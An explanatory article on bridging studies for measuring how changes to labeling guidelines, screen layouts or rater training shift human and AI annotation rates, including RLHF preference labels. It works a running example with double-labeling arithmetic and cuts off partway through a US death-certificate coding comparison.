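# Bridging Studies When Labeling Guidelines or Collection Modes Change

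## What a change of instrument does to a trend

A bridging study is a planned overlap between an old way of measuring something and a new one. Either both procedures run side by side for a time, or the same items pass through both, and the gap between the two sets of results shows roughly how much the new procedure alone changed the numbers. Statistical offices use these studies when they reword a questionnaire or move it from the telephone to the web. Companies that train AI models on human judgments also need them when they rewrite the instructions for their raters, since a jump in the results could come from the raters or from the instructions.

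### How a preference becomes a label

Chatbots such as ChatGPT get part of their behavior from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and record a preference label, which says which response is better, or by how much. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these labels, and the developer trains the chatbot toward responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the most common label format as a scale from strongly preferring response A to strongly preferring response B. A five-point version has a tie in the middle, while the eight-point version used in some early projects does not allow ties. Developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before training.

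Many of the raters work for outside vendors. The developer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions that cover corner cases and priorities, and the data then arrives in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. They spend the first weeks on calibration, working out more precisely what they want, so the instructions may still be changing when the first labels arrive. Lambert calls this one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and some of what outsiders know about current practice comes from leaks. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used internal documents to describe how OpenAI's contractors work. The contractors read a real user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT responses. According to one of their instruction guides, an excellent response has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

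A guideline, meaning the written instructions for judging an item, can settle how much warmth is appropriate or leave that to the rater. The guideline in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) leaves a good deal open. Its 16 raters chose between two research reports, with no ties allowed, after matching the researchers' own answers on at least 80 percent of 20 practice pairs. But the researchers deliberately set no fixed weights for the different qualities of a report, because they wanted to capture how people trade them off. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) goes further and has raters rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". By contrast, a Google rater said she chose whichever response best fitted the guidelines, according to Guardian reporting described in Casilli's *The Guardian Did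 the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). A label like hers is partly a judgment about a rule, so a new rule can reverse it even if her own taste hasn't changed.

An instrument is everything that turns a judgment into a recorded label: the labeling guideline, question wording, screen layout, response options and collection mode. The collection mode is the channel through which people answer, such as a face-to-face interview, a telephone call or a web form. Most of the evidence on what happens when an instrument changes comes from surveys, such as the US Current Population Survey, which introduced a new questionnaire in 1994, and the General Social Survey, which later moved to the web.

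### Why a developer would keep a series

Training needs fresh labels, but old ones are still useful for tracking whether what people want from a model changes over time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of caution, which people may prefer in a safety-critical domain and dislike in casual conversation. If people's general preference for caution also changes from year to year, a model trained on one year's labels will gradually stop matching what its users want.

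In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two waves, usually a few weeks apart. Each wave included six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written idea, which participants did not know would be repeated. Between the waves, the team tuned its AI system to the first ratings. The tuned system agreed better with those ratings, but its apparent gains in the second wave disappeared once the team subtracted the change in each participant's rating of the repeated idea.

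The score of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the data are compatible with no collective drift. The finding about individuals is firmer. A researcher's two scores for the identical idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For preference labels, the study is useful mostly for its design. Without the repeated idea, nobody could have checked whether higher ratings reflected better ideas or more lenient raters.

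Reading a trend requires a fixed set of items, which ordinary training labels don't provide. Developers want labels on responses from their current family of models, as Lambert explains, so the items change whenever the model does.

Suppose a developer keeps a fixed bank of 1,000 response pairs. In each pair, one response is more cautious than the other. For example, it adds a warning or declines part of the request. In 2025, raters using the old guideline preferred the more cautious response 50 percent of the time. The developer then revised the guideline, and in 2026 raters using the new one preferred the more cautious response 60 percent of the time. How much of the 10-point increase comes from a change in raters' judgments rather than the new guideline?

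### Three parts, one number

The observed change is a sum:

**observed change = change in judgments + change in who was measured + change in the instrument**

To make the parts exact, write P(guideline, raters, year) for the percentage of cautious choices that a given group of raters would make on the bank in a given year under a given guideline, with the rest of the instrument fixed. Then:

- the change in judgments is P(old, 2025 raters, 2026) − P(old, 2025 raters, 2025);
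- the change in who was measured is P(old, 2026 raters, 2026) − P(old, 2025 raters, 2026);
- the change in the instrument is P(new, 2026 raters, 2026) − P(old, 2026 raters, 2026).

Add the three lines and the middle quantities cancel, which leaves 60 − 50 = 10. The last line is the series break, the part of a change between two rounds that comes from the new instrument. Statisticians also call it a discontinuity. (The order of the steps is a convention. If the new guideline affects the 2025 raters differently from the 2026 raters, another order would divide the 10 points somewhat differently.)

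The trouble is that the developer has seen only two of the four quantities, the 50 and the 60. Nobody recorded what the 2025 raters would have chosen a year later, or what the 2026 raters would have chosen under the old guideline. That leaves one equation with three unknowns, and all of these histories fit it:

| Possible history | Judgments | Who was measured | Instrument | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
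| Raters came to value caution more | +10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| A more cautious group of raters replaced the old one | 0 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| The new guideline favors caution | 0 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Raters tired of caution, and the guideline hid it | −5 | +3 | +12 | +10 |

More labels would not help choose between the rows of the table. If each pair has one label and the labels are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, and it is larger if a few raters labeled most of the pairs. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise. With 100,000 pairs, the standard error would fall to about 0.2 points, but every row would fit as well as before.

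An unchanged figure can be just as misleading. Van den Brakel, Smith and Compton (2008) point out in *Quality procedures for survey transitions* that when a redesigned survey shows no change, the redesign may have offset a real one. If the 2026 figure had been 50 again, the developer might have reported stable preferences even though raters had shifted by 10 points and the guideline had moved the labels 10 points in the opposite direction.

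Any instrument has some bias, but van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2017), in *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns*, explain that it stays invisible as long as the process is constant. The same bias is in both rounds, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In their example from the Netherlands, the national statistics office replaced a face-to-face crime survey in 2005 with one that mixed telephone and face-to-face interviews and used a new questionnaire. It had no budget to run the old and new surveys in parallel. The estimated number of offences rose strongly and unexpectedly, at a time when the responsible ministry was trying to reduce crime. No one could tell from the figures before and after the change whether crime had risen or the new survey had raised the estimate.

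### What can hide in each part

Labels also change when none of the three parts does. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same response pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. People's tastes rarely change that much in three days, so most of the reversals are presumably noise. In a large bank of labels, reversals in opposite directions partly cancel, whereas a revised guideline can push many labels the same way.

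*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sorts such reversals by cause. A label may record a genuine preference, a preference the rater constructed on the spot, a "non-attitude" (an answer with no settled opinion behind it), or an artifact of the measurement. Of 44 cases of inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, only one counted as instability in a genuine preference. The sample is small and comes from a single dataset, but it is a reason not to assume that every changed label reflects a changed preference. The more widely used datasets cannot be analyzed this way because the same person seldom rates the same output twice.

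The second part, who was measured, can change abruptly in this line of work. More than 200 contractors on Google's AI products told HR Grapevine (*'Cut off'*, 2025) or other outlets that they had lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several OpenAI contractors were fired for having AI do their work, which would mean that some "raters" were not people. A draft OECD handbook on presenting statistics makes much the same distinction, separating errors of non-observation, such as gaps in coverage and non-response, from errors of observation, such as those from a faulty questionnaire.

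The distinction is not always clear, because a new guideline can also change who labels which items. In December 2024 Android Authority relayed a TechCrunch report on such a change for contractors who rated Google's Gemini model. They had been instructed to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, but under the new rule they were no longer to skip prompts that needed specialized knowledge. Even if the workforce stayed the same, the labels on specialist prompts would come from different people. This is a selection effect, a difference in results that arises because different people answer under each procedure. By the definitions above, it counts toward the series break because the guideline caused it, even if no rater read any response differently.

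### Why guidelines change anyway

In practice, few developers can leave a guideline unchanged, even if they would prefer to, because some rules turn out to be ambiguous once people apply them. *PrionNER* (2026), a project to label medical terms in papers on prion disease, lists its early labeling practices beside the final ones. At first the two annotators did not label "brain" as an anatomical location or "died" as a complication, but later they did, although the meaning of the words had not changed.

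Guidelines also change when new kinds of item appear. Fortune (2017) describes how Google, under criticism for search results that led to Holocaust denial sites, gave its search raters revised guidelines with a category for "offensive-upsetting" content. Cost is another motive for change, and was one reason for the telephone interviews in the Dutch crime survey. A measurement can also change while the text stays the same, because wording goes out of date. A guideline written when chatbots could not search the web might have had raters mark down any response that claimed to have looked something up. Applied to a model that does search, the same instruction would penalize accurate answers. The Scottish Government's *Guide to basic quality assurance in statistics* lists changes in both the wording and the interpretation of a question among the reasons for a sudden step in a series.

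Guidelines can also change quickly. The Google rater in Casilli said that they changed too fast for anyone to enforce them consistently. The running example simplifies this to a single clean switch, which is easier to handle than frequent revisions.

### Never revise, accept the break, or bridge

The OECD notes that many changes in definitions have no appreciable effect on a series, although in theory any inconsistency breaks it. Not every edit therefore calls for a response, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones do. Zwick (1992) reports that the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students, showed an apparently steep fall in reading proficiency between 1984 and 1986. Part of the fall came from seemingly minor changes to the test, including a change of order.

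NAEP has tried all three available responses to changes that may matter, as Shepard (2022) records in *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations*. One is never to revise the test. When new and more demanding tests came in during the 1990s, NAEP kept a separate Long-Term Trend assessment that used the earlier methods. This protects the comparison, but what the test measures may matter less each year, and an old test can miss progress in what schools now teach. Ho (2022), in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, describes this dilemma as a paradox, because measuring change requires a constant measure, yet a constant measure becomes less relevant as the subject changes.

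Another response is to revise the instrument and accept a break in the trend. NAEP started a new trend line in science in 2009 because it judged the new content too different to compare with earlier years. The OECD accepts that a complete break may be better than a series built on outdated concepts. A developer who did this would report 50 percent for 2025 and 60 percent for 2026, with a line between them to mark the break, and make no claim about the difference.

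The remaining response is to revise and bridge. NAEP started a new grade 12 mathematics trend in 2005 and substantially revised the framework in 2009, but a bridge study found the two versions similar enough to continue the trend. Bridging costs more than the alternatives because someone has to pay for both procedures during the overlap. The overlap may also show that the two are not comparable. For the 1,000 response pairs, a bridge would first have to supply P(old, 2026 raters, 2026), the percentage of cautious choices the 2026 raters would have made under the old guideline. That would isolate the series break. The rest of the 10 points would still mix changed judgments with changed raters, unless some of the 2025 raters had stayed on.

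## How far labels move when guidelines or screens change

A bridging study costs money, so it matters whether a new guideline could plausibly produce much of a 10-point rise. Several research teams have measured such effects experimentally, by giving comparable groups of raters the same items over the same period and changing only the instrument.

### Five layouts, one set of definitions

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, hired 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, and randomly assigned each of them to one of five screen layouts. The layouts differed only in how they arranged two questions, whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Everyone read the same tutorial, which defined both terms, and could reopen the definitions at any time. Each rater labeled up to 50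 tweets from a set of 3,000, and each tweet received three labels per layout.

| Layout | Labeled offensive (%) | Labeled hate speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 |
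| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 |

Changing only the arrangement of the screens, and not the definitions, moved the offensive-language rate by up to 7.4 points and the hate-speech rate by up to 6.7. An effect of that size would account for most of the rise in the running example.

The single screen produced the lowest rates for both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both options together may have led them to distinguish more sharply between the two. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Fatigue probably matters too. Raters who went through their tweets twice applied each label less often when its question came in the second pass. An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, summarized in the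 same paper, found a larger effect of order. Raters labeled 46.6 percent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 percent when it came second.

The team chose tweets on which earlier annotators had disagreed to varying degrees, so the set probably contains more borderline cases than a random sample would. Layout can affect the labels of borderline cases the most, so these figures don't describe Twitter as a whole. Figures from a bank of response pairs that are close in quality would have the same limitation.

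### From labels to models

The layout also affected models trained on the labels. For each layout, Kern and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on 2,250 of the tweets and tested them on the other 750. The models trained on single-screen labels were the worst at recognizing offensive language. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on offensive tweets and the accuracy on inoffensive ones, was 77.2 percent, compared with 79.2 to 80.2 percent for the others.

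The single-screen models' predictions of offensive language also differed from those of the other four groups. Agreement between the single-screen models and those groups was between 0.68 and 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among the other four. For hate speech, no layout stood out as clearly.

The choice of test labels also affected the scores. Offensive-language models scored below average on the single-screen labels, whichever layout they were trained on, while hate-speech models scored highest on those labels. Revising a guideline could therefore raise or lower a reward model's measured accuracy even if the model stays the same.

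Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a much larger effect when they added AI suggestions to the screen. Crowdworkers tagged 200 quotes from community conversations about COVID-19 with themes from a codebook, five workers to a quote. Some saw tags proposed by the language model GPT-4, and others worked unaided. In the unaided group, a majority of workers applied the tag "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, compared with 19 in the group that saw suggestions. The suggestions also raised GPT-4's average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false tags. It was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's tags were identical in both comparisons.

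Labels can also change with what raters do before the first item. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) had some raters talk briefly with an AI interviewer about their own experience of immigration, religion or gender before they labeled posts on that theme. They could refer to a summary of the conversation while they worked. These raters called posts "clearly harmful" 17.3 percent of the time, against 9.5 percent in a control group with the same posts and response options. The study had only 104 raters and 30 posts, all written to be ambiguous, and Munir and colleagues regard the effect as an upper bound. They also acknowledge that raters may have sensed what the researchers were looking for. Still, developers should treat a change in rater training as a change of instrument, even if the written guideline stays the same.

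### AI raters are steady until the design changes

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by using an AI rater to keep applying an old guideline after the human raters have switched. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested seven large language models on the 3,000 tweets from the human experiment, using 12 task designs. The designs varied in whether the prompt requested the two labels separately or together (in either order), whether it showed one tweet or six at a time, and whether it requested a confidence score. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same. Each model labeled every tweet three times under each design.

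When the model and design stayed the same, the three runs agreed closely. The median kappa, another measure that corrects agreement for chance, was 0.91. When only the design changed, the median fell to 0.76. The gap is approximate because the two figures come from slightly different versions of kappa. It may understate the effect of design, because the comparison across designs used each model's most common label over three runs, which removes some random variation. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave inconsistent labels even when nothing changed, but without it the medians are still 0.92 and 0.78.

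A developer that checked its AI rater only by running it again would learn little about how a new design would change the labels. Consistency checks on human raters have a similar limit. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass such a check, even if the developer meant something else.

The direction of the effect was hard to predict. Showing six tweets at a time raised the hate-speech rate by 11.0 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 8.8 in Mistral Large 3 and 3.6 in GPT-5.4. It lowered the rate by 4.2 points in Llama 3.1 70B, 3.3 in GPT-4o-mini, 2.2 in Mistral Medium 3.5 and 0.8 in Llama 4. A correction based on one model could therefore make the error worse in another. A developer might well switch to batching in the middle of a series, since it cut costs by about three quarters.

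Reiter and colleagues compared the five human layouts with the six AI designs that, like the human layouts, did not ask for confidence. Label rates varied more across the AI designs. The standard deviation of the offensive-language rate was 4.6 points for the AI designs and 3.3 for the human layouts, a ratio of 1.4. For hate speech, the standard deviations were 5.1 and 2.7 points, a ratio of 1.9.

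These ratios should not be treated as constants, because the designs differed. Half of the AI designs batched tweets, which no human layout did, and Llama 3.1 8B contributed some very large shifts. On the other hand, each human layout had its own group of raters, so part of the human spread is chance variation between groups. The more useful result is that a similar change had opposite effects on people and models, so a trial on human raters would have predicted the wrong direction for the AI raters. Asking both questions together lowered the offensive-language rate by about 6 points among people and raised it by about 3 points among the models when the offensive-language question came first.

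Ordinary margins of error don't include any of this variation. For 3,000 tweets, sampling error alone gives a 95 percent margin of about 1.5 points on the offensive-language rate. When Reiter and colleagues add the variation between runs and task designs, the margin rises to 11.1 points, and adding the choice of model raises it to 12.8. Here too, collecting more labels would reduce only the 1.5 points that come from sampling error.

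Confidence scores could help a developer find the items whose labels are most likely to change. About 93 percent of the time, a tweet whose GPT-5.4 label changed between designs had a lower average confidence score than a tweet whose label did not change. For some other models the figure was closer to 70 percent. But a developer cannot tell from the scores which way the overall rate will move, and asking for them is itself a design change, one that raised the average offensive-language rate by 2.3 points.

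Reiter and colleagues note that using the same design in every round keeps a trend comparable only if the design has the same effect each year. That may not hold when the design includes a hosted model, because the hosting company can change the model without changing the model's name.

### When the rules themselves change

All the experiments so far left the written definitions unchanged. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) studied an actual revision at Duolingo, the language-learning company. Duolingo tags short sentences with traits of the speaker they imply, such as "adult" or "vegetarian", so that the characters in its app say lines that suit them. Its original guideline was brief and left much to the annotators' judgment. Language experts wrote more detailed rules with help from a language model that summarized patterns in the old labels. For example, "This is a vegetarian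 restaurant" no longer counted as evidence of a vegetarian speaker, and "adult" came to cover professional and financial responsibilities as well as things like alcohol.

Annotators then relabeled about 3,000 texts in 11 languages under the new rules (about 2,400 for the diet and seriousness tags). Agreement between the old and new labels varied widely by tag. Kappa was 0.80 for "elderly" and 0.78 for "meat-eater", but 0.33 for "serious", 0.17 for "female" and 0.12 for "child".

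How far the labels moved also varied by language. For "male" and "female", kappa was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian and below 0.1 in English and Chinese. Much of the trouble with these tags came from whether annotators should infer a speaker's gender from their partner's, which the new rules forbid unless the text supports it. Presumably the earlier annotators in some languages were already labeling sentences as the new rules require. A single edit to a shared guideline can thus leave the series almost intact for one group of raters and break it for another, so a developer with raters in several countries can't assume that one estimate of the break applies to all of them.

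These low agreement figures are probably lower than a random sample of Duolingo's roughly 195,000 texts would give, because of how Gao and colleagues chose which texts to relabel. They had an AI model apply an early version of the refined rules, then deliberately picked about two texts where the model disagreed with the old labels for every one where it agreed. This is a sensible way to find mistakes and unclear rules, but it also favors the texts whose labels are most likely to change.

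The comparison also mixes the effect of the new rules with the effects of other changes. One annotator per language did the relabeling, and a senior expert checked some of the work. That annotator may not have assigned the original labels. Some revisions only corrected errors in the original labels. Nobody relabeled the same texts under the old rules to measure how much the labels would have varied anyway.

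Still, most projects offer less than this. *PrionNER* lists the rules that changed, but it merged its early rounds of labeling into one final version and does not formally compare the two sets of labels. Keeping the old labels takes almost no effort, and without them nobody can later check the effect of a revision.

Kappa counts changed labels without regard to direction, so even a clean kappa would not estimate the series break. If a new guideline changes 100 labels in the bank of 1,000 response pairs, all from the less cautious response to the more cautious one, the cautious share rises from 50 to 60 percent and kappa is 0.8, which most people would call good agreement. If 150 labels instead change toward caution and 150 change away from it, kappa drops to 0.4, but the share stays at 50 percent and the trend has no break. Protecting a trend requires the percentage under each guideline,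 which Gao and colleagues do not report for the old labels.

The text of a guideline also affects how AI raters label. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) compared a minimal prompt with the original human guideline and found that the guideline substantially improved performance on every dataset and for every model. This improvement in accuracy doesn't show which way label rates would move, because a more accurate rater may apply a label more or less often than before.

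### Moving a preference without moving the values behind it

Preference labels depend less obviously on a definition than labels for hate speech or speaker traits, since annotators only report which response they like better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing how people are asked could change their stated preferences without changing the underlying values. Participants compared two short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. They had all first learned the same scoring rules: each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50.

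Given those rules, there are two reasonable ways to choose between paths. One is to add up the points collected along each path, which the researchers call partial return. The other is to measure how far the driving fell short of the best available moves, which they call regret. A path that picks up coins while heading away from the goal may have a higher partial return than the alternative but also more regret. The researchers tried to push participants toward one standard or the other, then compared how well that standard predicted their choices with how well it predicted a control group's.

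In an experiment with about 40 people per group, displaying the relevant number beside each path worked for both standards, even though nobody told participants to use it. Training people to calculate the number also worked for both, with 10 people per group. When participants moved on to a different game, those who had learned to add up points still did so, but training in regret made no clear difference, perhaps because the calculation was tiring.

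The intervention closest to editing a line in a guideline changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, the outcomes question produced a small but statistically significant shift toward adding up points. The decision-making question produced a shift in the intended direction, but it could have been chance. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a third wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved choices toward regret, although it was meant to encourage a different standard.

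The groups were small, so the missing effects are weak evidence that wording is harmless. The study also measured how well a standard fitted people's choices, so its results do not convert into points on a scale like the cautious share. Paths on a grid are also much simpler than chatbot responses. The mechanism still carries over. People who had learned identical scoring rules gave different preferences because the instrument drew their attention to a different standard. A guideline to consider possible harm before helpfulness could likewise shift the preferences given by raters whose views on caution have not changed.

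### The missing experiment

Most of this evidence is about layout or what raters see beside an item, and much less is about the written guideline, which developers revise most deliberately. *WhoSaidIt* covers a real revision, but without random assignment or a random sample of texts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used random assignment, but varied only one question in a game. We can't estimate the likely size of the break in the running example from either study. The 7-point difference in the hate-speech experiment is a reason to check for a break, but not an estimate of its size.

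Evidence on preference labels over time is scarcer still. The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* covered three days and left the instructions unchanged. Raters were so inconsistent on responses they had labeled "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" labels. If weak preferences reverse that easily under the same instructions, a new guideline could probably reverse many of them too, but nobody has measured this over a year or across a guideline revision.

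A developer could measure the effect of a guideline change by randomly assigning raters to label a fixed bank of response pairs under the old or the new guideline, then repeating the experiment a year later with both guidelines still in use. The first round would give the size of the break, and the second would show whether it had stayed the same.

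## Labeling the same items under both guidelines

Double labeling means applying the old and the new guideline to the same items at about the same time. The items are identical and the period is too short for tastes to change much, so a gap between the two sets of labels comes mainly from the guidelines. In the running example, the developer could do this in 2026 in four steps:

1. Draw response pairs at random from the material that the trend describes. (Here the developer simply uses all 1,000 pairs in the bank.)
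2. Have raters label every pair under each guideline within the same few weeks, with the screen and response options unchanged.
3. Count the pairs with each combination of old and new labels.
4. Subtract the cautious share under the old guideline from the cautious share under the new one.

The items have to be drawn at random because hand-picked items, like many of those in the Duolingo study, can make a revision seem to change more labels than it does.

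Suppose the counts come out like this:

| | Cautious under new | Less cautious under new | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious under old | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| Less cautious under old | 100 | 360 | 460 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The old guideline gives 54 percent and the new one gives 60, a shift of 6.0 points. The 54 percent is the quantity that was missing earlier, P(old, 2026 raters, 2026). The series break therefore accounts for about 6 points of the 10-point rise, and the other 4, from 50 to 54, come from changed judgments, changed raters or both.

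### How precise the shift is

To find the standard error, score each pair by how its label changed: +1 if it is cautious only under the new guideline, −1 if it is cautious only under the old one, and 0 if the two labels match. The shift is the average score, (100 − 40)/1,000 = 0.060. The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, and every changed label has a squared score of 1. With b pairs cautious only under the new guideline, c only under the old one, and n pairs in all:

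**standard error, same pairs = √{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n}**

In the example, the standard error is √[(0.1400 − 0.0036)/1,000] = 0.0117, or about 1.2 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.7 to 8.3 points.

Now suppose the developer had drawn two separate samples of 1,000 pairs, one for each guideline. A yes-or-no label with share p has variance p(1 − p), and the variances of independent samples add up:

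**standard error, separate samples = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]**

With shares of 0.54 and 0.60, the standard error is √[(0.2484 + 0.2400)/1,000] = 0.0221, or about 2.2 points. Each sample would need about 3,600 pairs to match the precision of double labeling.

The difference arises because some pairs, such as those about drug doses, tend to be labeled cautious under any guideline. One of two separate samples may contain more of these pairs by chance, but when both guidelines are applied to the same sample, these pairs add equally to both shares. Double labeling therefore subtracts twice the covariance of the two labels from the variance. The covariance is the share of pairs labeled cautious under both guidelines minus the product of the two overall shares, 0.500 − 0.54 × 0.60 = 0.176. Subtracting twice that from 0.4884 leaves 0.1364, the variance in the first calculation.

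Both formulas ignore clustering by rater because they treat the 1,000 pairs as independent. A rater who is strongly influenced by a new line about risk will apply it to every pair they label. If 20 raters label 50 pairs each, even a correlation of 0.05 between one rater's scores multiplies the variance by 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 and raises the standard error from 1.2 points to about 2.2. A developer can allow for this by bootstrapping (recalculating the shift on many random redraws of the data), provided each redraw takes whole raters rather than single labels. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of how practice changes people's labels, used the same method but redrew whole texts, 10,000 times, to keep labels on the same text together.

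### Labels that would have changed anyway

In the example, 140 of the 1,000 labels changed. The revision may not have caused all of these changes, because raters also contradict themselves when the guidelines stay the same. *Text Annotation Handbook* (Stollenwerk, 2023) lists mood, tiredness and distraction among the reasons one person may label the same text differently on two days.

How often this happens depends heavily on the task. The annotator in *Correction as Annotation* (2026) marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents, whose stock phrases came up again weeks or months later. Earlier and later decisions matched more than 99 percent of the time, although the paper treats this as an upper bound because repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently. Labels that require interpretation are less stable. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide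 three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story. When the expert repeated the task months later, they divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels.

Preference labels seem closer to the myths than to the Latin. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same side again for 73.9 percent of the responses they had called "much better" but only 58.6 percent of those they had called "slightly better". The running example assumes steadier raters. If about a third of its labels had changed, say 190 toward caution and 130 away from it, the shift would still be 6.0 points, but its standard error would rise from 1.2 to 1.8. Double labeling therefore improves precision less when raters are inconsistent.

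To separate inconsistency from the effect of the revision, raters also have to label some pairs twice under the same guideline. Suppose they label 300 pairs twice under the old guideline and 24 labels change, 12 in each direction. At that 8 percent rate, about 80 labels in the full bank would change without any revision, 40 toward caution and 40 away from it. Ordinary inconsistency would then explain the 40 pairs that were cautious only under the old guideline, and the revision would have moved about 60 labels, nearly all of them toward caution. If instead no labels changed in the repeat test, the revision would have moved 100 labels toward caution and 40 away from it, which suggests that some of its wording works against its purpose. The series break is 6 points in both cases, but the developer has reason to read those 40 pairs only in the second.

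The changes cancel out in that repeat test, but they may not in others. Raters may grow stricter or more careless on a second pass, and if the second pass always uses the new guideline, the drift will look like an effect of the revision. Less consistent raters may also give different ratings on average. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Part of that gap may be an artifact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The gap is also between different people rather than between one person's first and second answers, but it would matter if the two guidelines went to groups that differed in consistency.

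If the repeat test showed a drift of 2 points toward caution, the developer could subtract it and estimate the series break at 4 points instead of 6. But with 300 pairs and 24 changed labels, the standard error of the drift is about 1.6 points. A small repeat set can therefore measure how often raters change their labels much better than it can detect a small drift. Varying the order of the two guidelines protects better against drift.

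### The same raters or different ones

If the same person labels a pair under both guidelines, their general leaning toward or away from caution cancels out in the comparison. But the two labels are no longer independent, because a rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which makes the shift between guidelines look too small. Hiding earlier choices and waiting a few days between labels helps, but probably less when the prompt is memorable.

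Carry-over is harder to prevent. A rater who has learned to consider possible harm first cannot unlearn it when returning to the old guideline. The old guideline's cautious share will come out too high, and the measured shift too small. Having everyone use the old guideline first avoids this but brings back drift. A compromise is to randomize the order, with half the raters starting on each guideline. Comparing only the first-pass labels avoids memory and carry-over effects but is less precise. If this comparison differs clearly from the one that uses both passes, the raters' first labels have probably influenced their second.

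Raters may have used the old guideline for a year and the new one for a week, so their first labels under the new guideline may differ from later ones. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* measured the effect of practice by having annotators label the same texts before and after the main job. A developer could repeat part of the double labeling once raters are used to the new guideline.

Using different raters for each guideline removes memory and carry-over effects but adds differences between raters, which can be large. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), an annotator who joined in the third round found stigma in 66.7 percent of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0 and 24.7 percent. If only the newcomer had used a revised guideline, the revision would have seemed to more than double the rate.

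Random assignment prevents a systematic bias of this kind, but it works well only with enough raters. Suppose raters' personal rates of choosing the cautious response have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 raters per guideline, differences between raters alone give the shift a standard error of 10 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 3.2 points. Adding raters would reduce this error, but adding pairs would not. For a developer with a small, steady workforce, it is usually better to have the same raters use both guidelines in random order. With hundreds of raters available, separate groups are cleaner. Both groups still label the same items, whereas in a parallel run the items differ too.

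### Coding the same deaths twice

The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) avoided most of these problems by having software do nearly all the labeling. The task was to assign each death a single underlying cause from what a doctor wrote on the death certificate, using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). NCHS used the ninth revision, ICD-9, for deaths from 1979 to 1998 and the tenth, ICD-10, for deaths from 1999. ICD-10 had about 8,000 categories instead of 5,000 and new rules for choosing among the conditions on a certificate. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) explains that NCHS recoded under ICD-10 1,852,671 death certificates from 1996 that already had ICD-9 codes. Such studies, also called bridge-coding studies, go back at least to the fifth revision, which took effect in 1939.

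For each cause of death, NCHS calculated a comparability ratio:

**comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9**

The numerator and denominator come from the same set of certificates. A ratio above 1 means the new revision assigns more deaths to the cause. In the running example, the equivalent ratio for cautious choices would be 600/540, or 1.11.

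| Cause of death | ICD-9 | ICD-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 |
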